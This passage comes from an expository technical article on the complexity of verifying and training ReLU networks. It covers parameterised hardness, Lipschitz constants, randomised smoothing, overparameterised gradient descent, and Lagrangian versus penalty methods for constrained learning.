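| 10 | 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 5.4 hours |
| 100 | 10²⁰⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹³ years |

The estimate is far too high in the last row, since 100 ReLUs have only 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. The true count is still hopeless.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that lists the regions of deeper networks. It first divides the input space along the boundaries of the first hidden layer. Inside each region, the ReLUs of the second hidden layer receive linear functions of the input, so their boundaries are flat there too. The algorithm divides the region along these boundaries and repeats the process through the last hidden layer. In each final region, only a linear problem remains, which the algorithm can solve quickly.

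Each hidden layer multiplies the number of regions by at most about nᵈ. The paper counts the output as a layer, so a network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden ones and at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. The number of inputs, d, and the number of layers are both in the exponent, while the width, n, is the base. With 100 ReLUs per layer and two inputs, adding a second hidden layer raises the estimate from 10⁴ to 10⁸. With ten inputs, the estimate rises from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰.

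These figures are upper limits, and good verifiers never visit most of the regions. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, which gives an estimate of 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, regions. Yet the winner of VNN-COMP 2026 took about two seconds on many of the ACAS Xu instances.

### Hardness with few inputs

The construction in the previous section gives the network one input for every variable in a formula, so it does not rule out a method that is fast when the number of inputs, d, is small. Parameterised complexity studies this possibility by treating d separately from N, the total length of the network's description. Ideally, the running time would be f(d) · Nᶜ, such as 2ᵈ · N, where f can be any function but the power c is fixed. A problem that can be solved in such a time is called fixed-parameter tractable. For N = 1,000 and d = 10, 2ᵈ · N is about a million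 steps, whereas Nᵈ is 10³⁰.

Froese and colleagues show that verification almost certainly has no algorithm of the better kind, even for networks with one hidden layer. Their proof starts from a standard hard problem about a graph whose points have k different colours. The problem is to decide whether one can pick a point of each colour so that a line joins every pair of picked points, and it gets harder as k grows.

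The network gets one input per colour. Suppose the red points carry the numbers 1 and 2, the green points 4 and 8, and the blue points 13 and 21. No two pairs of these numbers have the same sum, so a sum identifies a pair. The network adds up six terms, one for each colour and one for each pair of colours. A colour's term rises in a narrow spike to 1 when the input equals the number of a point of that colour. A pair's term does the same when the two inputs add up to the sum for two joined points. If lines join 2, 4 and 13 to one another, all six terms equal 1 at the input (2, 4, 13), and the output is 6. If no three points of different colours are all joined to one another, every input, including fractional ones, makes at least one term zero, so the output never exceeds 5.

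Each spike takes three ReLUs, so a larger graph needs more ReLUs. The number of inputs depends only on the number of colours, so a graph with thousands of points in ten colours becomes a network with ten inputs.

The resulting lower bound on a verifier's running time depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that no algorithm can solve satisfiability for three-part clauses in 2^(o(n)) steps, where n is the number of variables and o(n) is any quantity that grows more slowly than n. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which would still permit an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can decide in f(d) · N^(o(d)) steps whether a network's output is ever positive. The exponent of N has to grow in proportion to d, as it does when an algorithm lists all the regions, so listing them is close to optimal in this sense.

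The exponent only has to grow in proportion to d, so the theorem allows an algorithm that takes N^(d/10) steps. For N = 100 and d = 100, that would be 10²⁰ steps instead of the 10²⁰⁰ that Nᵈ gives. Nobody has such an algorithm for all networks, but the theorem does not rule out large practical gains.

Depth makes verification harder in two ways. Theorists sort problems that are probably not fixed-parameter tractable into classes W[1], W[2] and so on, each at least as hard as the one before. Froese and colleagues prove that verifying networks with ℓ layers is hard for class W[ℓ − 1] when d is the parameter. They also prove that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input if the number of layers can grow. This is because one number can encode several others in its digits, as 472 encodes 4, 7 and 2, and successive layers can extract the digits one at a time. For a fixed number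 of inputs, the exponent in the running time must therefore grow in proportion to the number of layers.

### Lipschitz constants

One popular shortcut uses a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Suppose the right label's score is at least 1 higher than every other score, and each of these differences has a Lipschitz constant of 10. Then no input change smaller than 0.1 can alter the label. The same constant would give a guarantee around every input for which one label has a clear lead.

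Computing that number is no easier than verification. For one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues prove the same kind of lower limit on running time, with an exponent proportional to d. Several other groups they cite independently proved hardness in d for most of the usual distance measures, which makes the result more secure.

With two hidden layers, even a rough estimate of the Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. Subtracting 5 from the output of the network for the coloured graph and applying one more ReLU gives a new network. If the graph has no suitable triple, this network outputs zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is zero. Otherwise the constant is positive. An estimate that is correct to within any fixed factor, even a million, must be zero in the first case and positive in the second, so it would solve the graph problem. Safe upper limits are easy to compute, for example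 by multiplying the largest magnifications of the individual layers. But this product can greatly exceed the true constant, because the input that one layer magnifies most is rarely the one that the next layer magnifies most.

### Cases that stay easy

If d and ℓ are both small and fixed, n^((ℓ−1)d) is a polynomial in n, and listing the regions is practical. For a network with one hidden layer and any number of inputs, an algorithm can quickly determine whether the output is zero everywhere, or whether the function is convex (a straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph). An algorithm can also determine whether two different inputs ever give the same output in about (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial number of steps. All three questions become hard with a second hidden layer.

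Restricting the weights also makes the problem easier. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are zero or positive, which makes the function convex at any depth. Froese and colleagues show how to compute its Lipschitz constant in polynomial time when distance is the sum of the changes to all inputs. When distance is the largest change to any single input, as in the pixel specifications, their method's running time is 2ᵈ times a polynomial, where d is the number of inputs, so it is feasible for 20 inputs but not for 784.

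Answering the one-layer questions or restricting the weights does not settle the basic safety question of whether a general network's output stays below a threshold. The positive results on that question cover only networks in which the number of inputs times the number of layers is small.

### Very narrow networks

Verification can be hard even for networks with few units in each layer. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied networks with many thin layers and a single input between 0 and 1. With one unit per layer, the output can only rise or only fall as the input grows, and verification takes polynomial time, but with four it is NP-complete. The complexity for two or three units per layer is still unknown.

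The proof again encodes a formula in a network, but now one input must hold the values of all the variables. The proof writes these values as digits in base 4, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For two variables, "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. To read the first digit, the network computes a function that equals 1 up to ½, rises in a straight line to 3 at ¾ and stays there. At 7/16 it gives 1. Multiplying the input by 4 and subtracting this digit gives ¾, from which the same function reads the second digit, 3. Later layers repeat the process and check the clauses one by one.

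Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves a gap between numbers whose first digit is 1 and numbers whose first digit is 3. The output of a ReLU network can't jump, but it can rise continuously across this gap. Binary digits would not work because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½.

Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, and some of them might produce a false "satisfied". If the verifier only has to consider valid codes, the problem is already NP-complete at width three. To cover all inputs, the proof adds a filter that detects numbers too far from any usable code, and the fourth unit stores its result.

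The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, which it needs because codes for 300 variables can differ by as little as 2 · 4⁻³⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸¹. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer could verify a real network with one 32-bit input by trying them all. The theorem shows that limiting the width cannot make verification easy in general, but it gives no reason to expect difficulty with small networks on actual hardware. The construction with coloured points needs less precision, because its numbers don't have to grow faster than the cube of the number of points.

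### Networks in a loop

A controller reads the state of an aircraft or robot, acts, then reads the new state and acts again, so a guarantee has to cover a sequence of steps. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) isolate this difficulty in *Iterated Narrow Networks* by feeding a network's output back to it as its next input. Their networks have four inputs, four outputs and at most four units per layer. They ask whether any starting point in a given box leads to a forbidden region.

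The answer depends on how the problem writes T, the limit on the number of steps. If T is written as a row of T strokes, a limit of a million takes a million symbols, and the problem is NP-complete. It amounts to verifying one long network made of T copies. In binary, a million takes only 20 digits, so a short description can require exponentially many steps. The problem is then complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose witnesses may take exponential time to check. Theorists have proved, without assuming P ≠ NP or any other conjecture, that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NEXP-complete problems.

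With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm, however long it runs, can give the right answer for every network. A program can run the loop and report a violation if one occurs, but until then it cannot in general determine whether one will.

The proof makes the network simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The first of the four numbers stores the tape to the left of the machine's current position, in the same base-4 code as before. The second stores the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape, and the third is scratch space. The fourth is an error flag that starts at zero, becomes positive if the machine ever reads an invalid digit, and never decreases. The forbidden region contains only points where this flag is zero, so a starting point that does not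 encode a proper tape cannot reach it by accident. A constant number of passes through the network carries out one step of the machine, so the loop reaches the forbidden region exactly when the machine halts in its final state. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for all machines whether this happens.

The undecidability result holds even when the box of starting points is a single point. The difficulty then comes entirely from repeated use, since there is no large input space to cover. One fixed network can simulate every possible machine, with the program encoded in the starting point.

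Approximation does not help, because estimating the worst output to within any error below ¼ is just as hard in all three settings. Smoother units than ReLU do not help much either. With six such units per layer and a limit written in unary, the problem is still NP-complete even if the verifier may ignore near misses. The proofs do not cover attention, so they do not directly apply to language models, although these also run in a loop to generate text one word at a time.

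This result also depends heavily on exact arithmetic. On a real computer, four 64-bit numbers have at most 2²⁵⁶ combinations, so the loop must eventually repeat itself and the question is decidable in principle, though there are too many states to list in practice. The construction also needs a network that magnifies differences. Each shift of the tape multiplies a number by 4, so an error grows by a factor of about a million in ten shifts. The authors believe that the two harder results do not apply to networks that never magnify differences, but they have not proved it.

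Engineers usually want controllers that damp disturbances, and they can prove that a controller stays safe indefinitely by finding a set of states that contains every permitted start, excludes the forbidden region and cannot be left in one step. Checking the last condition is an ordinary single-step verification problem. Undecidability means that no procedure can settle every case by finding such sets, but an engineer may still find one for a particular controller.

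### What random samples can prove

Random testing gives a weaker guarantee, but one that does not depend on the network's input dimension or its number of parameters or layers. Suppose a tester draws N independent inputs and the network handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ᴺ, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/N. A thousand clean tests give a limit of 0.3 per cent, and the three million from the earlier example give one in a million. For 99.9 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9.

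As with the forecasts described earlier, the samples must come from the distribution that the network will face in use. They must also be new each time the network is retrained. If a developer retrains a network until it passes the same thousand tests, those tests no longer give a reliable estimate of how often it fails, because the network has been fitted to them.

Even a correct limit of this kind leaves much unproved. The box of half-width 0.1 around one picture of a seven takes up at most 5⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the space of all pictures. A network could misread every picture in that box and still pass any feasible number of tests drawn uniformly from the whole space, but an attacker who starts from the seven would find the failures immediately.

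A tester could instead draw the samples from inside the box, but the number needed can still grow exponentially with dimension. Suppose the network violates its specification at some point by a margin m, and its output changes by at most L times the largest change to any input. Every point within m/L of that point then violates the specification too. To find this patch reliably, the tester needs roughly as many samples as the number of such patches that would fill the box. If the patch is a fifth as wide as the box in each of d directions, that number is 5ᵈ, the same as the earlier covering number.

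### Randomised smoothing

Samples can support a worst-case guarantee if the developer is willing to change the classifier. In randomised smoothing, the new classifier g takes a picture x, makes many copies with random noise added to every pixel, runs the original classifier f on each and returns the most frequent label. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the label given by g cannot change within a distance

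> R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x. Here p_A is the probability that f gives the winning label on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Distance means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, also called the ℓ₂ distance. If the winner has 99 per cent, the runner-up 1 per cent and σ is 0.5, then R is about 1.16.

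With two labels, the formula follows from the worst f consistent with the measured probability. This f has a flat boundary between the two labels. If the boundary is at distance R from x, noise crosses it only when its component towards the boundary exceeds R, so p_A = Φ(R/σ) however many pixels there are. An attacker who moves x towards the boundary by less than R still leaves most noisy copies on the winning label's side.

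Because the proof does not depend on the internal structure of f, the method also works for networks far too large for a complete verifier. Cohen and his co-authors certified 49 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, under any change of ℓ₂ size below 0.5.

The guarantee applies to g, not to f, and covers one picture at a time, and each prediction requires many runs of f. It also holds only with high confidence, because p_A must be estimated from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the calculation behind the 3/N rule gives 99.9 per cent confidence that p_A is at least 0.99993. This limits R to about 3.8σ, even if f never makes a mistake.

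Dimension matters again when the specification limits the change to each pixel separately. Changing all d pixel values by ε moves the picture an ℓ₂ distance of ε√d, so a certified ℓ₂ radius R covers arbitrary per-pixel changes only up to R/√d. For a colour photograph with 150,528 input values, √d is about 388. A radius of 1 therefore covers changes of only 0.0026 (0.66/255) per value, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

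Certifying one full step, 1/255, requires a radius of 1.52. With σ = 0.25, the winning label would need a probability of about 1 − 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and confirming this with 95 per cent confidence would take about five billion noisy copies, all of which f would have to give that label. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9988 is enough, but f then has to classify the picture despite noise half as large as the difference between black and white.

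In 2020, Avrim Blum, Travis Dick, Naren Manoj and Hongyang Zhang proved that using another kind of noise does not avoid this problem if the guarantee must hold for every possible f. Noise that protects against per-pixel changes of ε must have a typical size proportional to ε√d in nearly all pixels. Greg Yang and colleagues proved a matching limit the same year for methods that use only the frequencies of the labels.

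A short calculation shows where the √d comes from. Let s be the typical size of the noise in a pixel. Let f add up the values of all d pixels, each with a plus or minus sign, and compare the total with a threshold. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its sign moves the total by εd. Averaged over all patterns of signs, the noise moves the total by about s√d, so for at least one pattern it moves the total by no more than that. With that pattern, f can separate the attacked picture from the original despite the noise, unless s√d is at least comparable to εd. The noise therefore hides the attack for every pattern only if s is at least proportional to ε√d.

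Larger noise is less harmful when the extra pixels are redundant. Storing a photograph at twice the resolution in each direction doubles √d. But averaging each block of four pixels halves the independent noise, so a classifier can tolerate twice the σ. R then doubles too, and the per-pixel radius R/√d stays the same. The loss is most serious when the additional inputs carry new information that averaging would destroy.

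A method that used details of the particular f, such as its weights, could in principle exceed these limits, but it would have to analyse the network's internals, which smoothing was designed to avoid.

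## Why the search over parameters is non-convex

Verification takes the parameters θ as given, but training has to find them. The loss is a non-convex function of θ, so a point halfway between two good solutions can be bad.

### Two good solutions with a bad midpoint

A network with one input x and the output ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x) can compute |x|. The weights (1, −1) do this, because one ReLU handles the positive inputs and the other handles the negative ones. The weights (−1, 1) also work, since they only swap the two ReLUs. Halfway between these solutions is (0, 0), where the output is zero for every x. With two examples, x = 1 and x = −1, which both have the answer 1, the average squared error is 0 at each solution and 1 at the midpoint. A convex loss is never higher at a midpoint than the average of its values at the two ends, so this loss is not convex.

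The same argument works for every network with a hidden layer. Renumbering the n hidden units, together with their weights, leaves the function unchanged, so a solution usually has n! equally good copies. If the loss were convex, the average of all these copies would be at least as good as the original. But in that average every hidden unit has the same weights, so the network can compute only what a network with one hidden unit can. The loss is therefore non-convex whenever n units can fit the data better than one.

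Gradient descent does not always reach one of the two equally good valleys. Suppose it starts at (0.2, 0.4). For x = 1 the output is 0.6, which is too low, so both weights rise. For x = −1 both ReLUs are off, so small changes to the weights do not affect the output. The search stops at (0.4, 0.6), where the output is correct for x = 1 but is 0 for x = −1. The average loss is ½, and no small change lowers it. If both starting weights are negative, the search gets stuck in the same way with the two inputs swapped, so with random signs gradient descent fails half the time.

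Extra units make the trap less likely. If the network sums ten such ReLUs instead of two, the search gets stuck this way only when all ten weights start with the same sign, which has a probability of 1 in 512.

### The cost of an exact fit

Theorists usually turn training into a yes-or-no question. Given a network's structure, a finite set of examples and a threshold, do any parameters bring the total loss down to the threshold? With a threshold of zero, the network has to fit every example exactly.

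Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights allow a network of only three units, two hidden and one output, to classify a given set of examples correctly. The inputs are lists of zeros and ones, and each unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough and 0 otherwise. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) draws the modest conclusion from the theorem that the existence of good weights gives no general reason to expect that a procedure will find them.

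Goel, Klivans, Manurangsi and Reichman proved that training a ReLU network is NP-hard even without a hidden layer, a result summarised in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026). A single ReLU is hard to train only when no exact fit exists. If an exact fit exists, it is easy to find, because each positive target output gives a linear equation for the weights and each zero target gives a linear inequality. When no exact fit exists, the search also has to decide for which examples the ReLU should be on.

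With one hidden layer and one output, an algorithm can search through these decisions. For each hidden unit, it tries every way to divide the examples into those that switch the unit on and those that leave it off, and both signs for the unit's output weight. The size of the output weight doesn't matter because it can be moved into the incoming weights, as in 3 · ReLU(z) = ReLU(3z). Once the on/off states are fixed, only a linear problem remains, as in verification. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) credits this algorithm to Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee. Its running time is exponential in the number of hidden units and inputs, but it shows that the problem is in NP. Froese and Hertrich proved that the problem is NP-hard with as few as two inputs.

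Choosing the smallest adequate network is also hard. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that minimising the number of hidden units in such networks is NP-hard, even with a single input.

### Equations written as training examples

The search just described no longer works when the network has two outputs. Each hidden unit then has two output weights, and only one of them can move into the incoming weights. The other still multiplies unknowns, so the conditions for an exact fit are polynomial equations rather than linear ones. Deciding whether such equations have a real solution is a problem in ∃ℝ, the class introduced earlier that theorists believe is larger than NP.

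Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, showed how examples can force the weights to satisfy such equations. Their network has one hidden layer and no ReLUs, so each neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. If an input reaches an output along a single path with weights y and z, an input of 1 produces the output y · z. An example with input 1 and answer 1 therefore forces y · z = 1. If three paths with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ meet at the same output, and the other weight on each path is 1, an example with all three inputs set to 1 and answer 0 forces w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0. The construction also provides a weight equal to −x for every variable x, so x + y = z can be written as x + y + (−z) = 0.

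Constraints of the forms x · y = 1 and x + y = z are enough to express every problem in ∃ℝ. For example, x · y = 1 and y + y = x give x² = 2, so x must be √2 or −√2. Bertschinger and colleagues proved a more general result: for every number that solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, there is a set of examples with only rational entries that no network of the given size can fit exactly without using that number. When the number is irrational, a search that stores its weights to any finite number of decimal places cannot fit the examples exactly.

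Abrahamsen and colleagues chose their network's connections to make it hard to train. Their examples would have been easy to fit with a fully connected network, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Bertschinger and colleagues later proved that training is ∃ℝ-complete even for fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer. This holds even if the examples have only 13 different answers.

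A different encoding made this possible. Many combinations of weights compute the same function in a fully connected network, so a single weight cannot reliably store a variable. The proof uses the shape of the function instead. Each ReLU adds one bend to the function's graph. With four ReLUs and one input, a series of examples can fix the whole graph except for the slope of one piece, which serves as the variable. A second input stretches each such graph into a strip across the plane. An example placed where several strips cross fixes the sum of their contributions, which gives constraints such as x + y = z.

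The second output lets the proof encode multiplication. The position of a bend depends only on the weights into the hidden unit, so both outputs must bend in the same places. In a simplified case, suppose both outputs are zero up to a bend at distance b to the left of position 0, and that one must reach 1 at position 0 and the other at position 1. Their slopes are then 1/b and 1/(b + 1), which are 1 and ½ when b = 1, and ½ and ⅓ when b = 2. No linear equation relates the two slopes for every b. The proof places its examples so that a relation of this kind becomes X · Y = 1.

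Like several results on verification, the ∃ℝ theorems assume exact arithmetic. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) showed that training deep ReLU networks becomes NP-complete when the parameters must have a limited number of digits. This is still hard, but no harder than satisfiability. Under the same limit, training networks that square their intermediate values is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a satisfiability formula, because squaring can double the number of digits in every layer.

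Most developers only need to come within a small error of the best possible loss, and Abrahamsen and colleagues did not settle whether this is equally hard. They call ∃ℝ-completeness an indication of practical difficulty and "not an ultimate truth".

### Why large networks are easy to train

Gradient descent routinely brings the training loss of large networks close to zero, so practitioners could object that the problem isn't intractable in practice. It does so even when researchers replace all the labels with random ones, so its success can't be explained by real data being especially orderly.

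Part of the explanation is that a sufficiently large network always has an exact fit. Suppose three examples lie at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line and have the answers 5, 0 and 7. The function

> 5 · ReLU(x) − 10 · ReLU(x − 1) + 12 · ReLU(x − 2)

fits all three. Each ReLU is zero for the examples to its left, so one can choose the output weights one at a time, from left to right, without disturbing an earlier answer. With many inputs, a weighted sum with random weights almost certainly gives every example its own position, and the same method works. A network with as many hidden units as examples can therefore fit any data set in which no input appears with two different answers, and finding the weights takes very little computation.

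This construction does not show whether gradient descent, which starts from random weights, succeeds. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent also succeeds if the hidden layer is wide enough. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, and they train only the hidden weights, keeping the output weights fixed at random signs.

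The proof follows the network's predictions instead of its weights. Let uᵢ be the current prediction on example i and yᵢ the right answer. If the steps of gradient descent are very small, each prediction changes at the rate

> duᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ · (yⱼ − uⱼ).

The number Hᵢⱼ measures how strongly an error on example j moves the prediction on example i. For inputs of length 1, it is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs, multiplied by the share of hidden units that are on for both.

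When two inputs are perpendicular, H has ½ on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so each error shrinks independently at a rate of ½. When the inputs are only 10 degrees apart, the off-diagonal entries of H are about 0.465 for a very wide network, so the two predictions change by almost the same amount. If one prediction is too high and the other is too low by the same amount, the corrections nearly cancel and the errors shrink at a rate of only 0.035. The smallest rate, λ₀, is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel, and the total squared error then falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t).

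This argument requires H to stay nearly constant during training, even though H depends on which ReLUs are on. It stays nearly constant when there are very many hidden units, because each weight then has to move only a tiny distance to correct the predictions, and few ReLUs switch. The network therefore behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters, for which the squared error is convex. The loss is still non-convex overall, but gradient descent stays close enough to its starting point for this approximation to hold.

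The width in this theorem grows in proportion to n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where n is the number of examples and δ is the permitted probability of failure. For a thousand examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸. Other researchers have extended and improved the result:

- *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) covers deep networks, including two common designs for image recognition, provided the data are not degenerate.
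- Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the width needed for deep networks, for which earlier conditions had reached n²⁴.
- For one hidden layer, *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) requires the number of parameters to exceed a multiple of n². In experiments, a multiple of n seems to be enough.

*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) acknowledges that its proof needs networks far wider than realistic ones. The weights of useful networks probably also move further from their starting values than these proofs allow. Two papers from 2026 address these limits but reach weaker conclusions. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) shows that if gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges, it converges to a best solution, provided that the network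 is wide enough and its starting weights cover the whole parameter space densely. This result now extends to a single attention layer, but it gives no bound on how long convergence takes. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) needs only one very wide block and lets the weights move freely. It proves that training gets close to a stationary point, where the loss is locally flat, but not that this point is always a best solution.

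These theorems don't contradict the hardness results, which apply to networks whose size is fixed in advance and to examples chosen so that the network can barely fit them, if at all. Bertschinger and colleagues note that their problem would be trivial with more hidden units than examples, so the number of examples in their construction is at least proportional to the number of hidden units. In the overparameterisation theorems, the developer can enlarge the network until an exact fit certainly exists and is easy to reach. Someone who needs a small network, perhaps because a verifier has to analyse it, gives up part of this advantage.

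The theorems also cover only the listed examples. The three-ReLU function above outputs 56 at x = 10, but the examples don't determine what the value there should be. Because the theorems also apply to random labels, zero training loss is not enough to conclude that a network behaves well on other inputs.

### A model that no penalty weight selects

Many developers want a low loss together with a requirement, such as a limit on unfair or unsafe outputs. The usual method is to add a penalty to the loss and minimise

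> loss + c · violation,

where the developer chooses the penalty weight c before training. Suppose training can produce only three models, and the requirement is a violation of at most 0.6.

| Model | Loss | Violation | Score at c = 0.5 | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B is the best model that meets the requirement, since A breaks it and C has a higher loss. But no value of c gives B the lowest score. B beats A only if c is at least 1.5 and beats C only if c is at most ⅔. Below c = 1 the method selects A, and above c = 1 it selects C. On a graph of loss against violation, B lies above the straight line from A to C, and a weighted sum can never select such a point.

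This could not happen if the loss and the violation were convex functions of θ, because some θ between A and C would do at least as well as the line between them. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example with a continuous parameter. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. For ε = 0.6, the best choice is x ≈ 0.644, with a loss of 0.8. Every fixed penalty weight leads either to x = π/2, which breaks the constraint, or to x = 0, which satisfies it by more than necessary and has a loss of 1.

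### Multipliers that adjust during training

Lagrangian methods change the penalty weight during training. For the three models, they use the function

> loss + λ · (violation − 0.6),

called the Lagrangian. The number λ, called a multiplier, starts at zero. In each round, the method picks the model with the lowest value, then raises λ if that model's violation is above 0.6 and lowers it, though never below zero, if the violation is under 0.6.

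At λ = 0 the method picks A. With a step size of 0.1, λ then rises by 0.04 per round until it passes 1. The method switches to C, λ falls by 0.06, and the method switches back to A. In the long run, it picks A in 60 per cent of rounds and C in 40 per cent. The average loss is 0.4 and the average violation is exactly 0.6, but the method never picks B. A developer who stops training at an arbitrary moment gets either a model that breaks the requirement or one that loses too much performance.

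One solution is a lottery that uses A with a probability of 60 per cent and C otherwise. Its average loss is 0.4, which is lower than B's. But a lottery is awkward in practice because the developer has to store several models and the same person could receive different decisions on different days. The difference of 0.2 between B's loss and the best lower bound that any λ gives is called the duality gap.

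Real training can show the same oscillation. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, trained a classifier under several fairness constraints. After its accuracy had settled, the classifier violated each constraint but one in 30 to 45 per cent of the iterations, and it violated at least one in 85 per cent of those shown.

Damping can help when the parameters are continuous. In the example with cos x, the simple version of the method does not converge, so Ramirez and colleagues made the penalty depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated total, a standard technique in control engineering. With enough of this damping, the method found the correct x for every limit they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

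### When the duality gap almost vanishes

In the example with three models, the gap exists because B is the only model between A and C. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021), Chamon, Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for classification if the search may use a sufficiently rich class of functions. The proof also requires that some function satisfies the constraints with room to spare and that no single input has a positive probability. It doesn't require the losses to be convex.

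The lottery is unnecessary if the class of functions is rich enough. A single model can then divide the possible inputs into two representative groups, copying A on 60 per cent of them and C on the other 40 per cent. This model always gives the same answer to the same input, and it has the same average loss (0.4) and average violation (0.6) as the lottery. If individual inputs had large probabilities, dividing them in the right proportions might be impossible.

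A network with finitely many parameters can't represent every combined function, but a large one can come close. Chamon and colleagues show that the gap is then at most

> Mν(1 + Λ).

M limits how quickly the losses change with the network's output. ν measures how far, on average, a function in the rich class can be from the nearest function the network can compute. Λ is the sum of certain multipliers and is large when the constraints greatly reduce performance. For example, if M = 1, ν = 0.01 and Λ = 4, the gap is at most 0.05. Larger networks have a smaller ν, so in this respect size also helps with constraints.

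A small gap guarantees that the Lagrangian gives nearly the right loss, but the model that minimises it may still break a constraint. Elenter and colleagues proved that, under stronger assumptions, including losses that are convex in the network's output, every model that minimises the Lagrangian at the best multipliers almost satisfies the constraints. Their bound on the error shrinks with the square root of ν, so making the bound 10 times smaller requires an approximation 100 times better.

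Their algorithm also has to find the θ that minimises the Lagrangian in every round, a non-convex training problem that can be NP-hard or worse. The duality results show that the right multipliers nearly remove the difficulty that constraints add, assuming the ordinary training problem can already be solved. That assumption is often reasonable for large networks, but experience with gradient descent supports it better than any theorem does.

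### The dispute over constraints and penalties

Researchers still disagree about whether Lagrangian methods are worth the effort. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) reported that they performed worse than simple penalties in deep image networks, despite their theoretical advantages. *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020) found that they greatly reduced violations in models of energy networks and in fairness tasks. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) preferred penalties, citing unstable training and a failure to converge with Lagrangian methods.

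Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is usually the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. They object that penalties miss some solutions and that the penalty coefficient c does not state the requirement. A developer who wants a violation of at most 0.6 has to guess which c produces it, and each guess takes a full training run. In one example, the developer needed seven runs to make half of a network's parameters zero, while a constrained method could reach the target in one. They also worry about accountability, because a developer can lower c and call it routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible decision. A language model that was supposed to give no unsafe answers might give a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful.

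They tested the argument on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 values across a wide range, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes for λ. None of the penalty weights came within one percentage point of the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. At the target, the Lagrangian method was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for the closest penalty weight that met the requirement. They concede that a finer search might find a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15, so the test mainly shows that λ is easier to tune. Each training run took only about five seconds, so the test is weak evidence about large models.

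Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a penalty. The 2024 paper on vision-language models uses a ReLU to penalise only the amount by which a value exceeds its limit. In the three-model example, this penalty would be c · max(0, violation − 0.6). It would be zero for B and C and 0.4c for A, so B would be selected for every c above 1.5. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly say that their criticism does not cover classical methods that penalise only violations. Their case is strong against a fixed weight on the whole quantity, but it does not show that every penalty fails.

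They also accept that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a model that satisfies a constraint on the training data may violate it on new data. They point out that penalties have the same problem with new data, but this does not help a developer who needs a guarantee.

### Averages can hide violations

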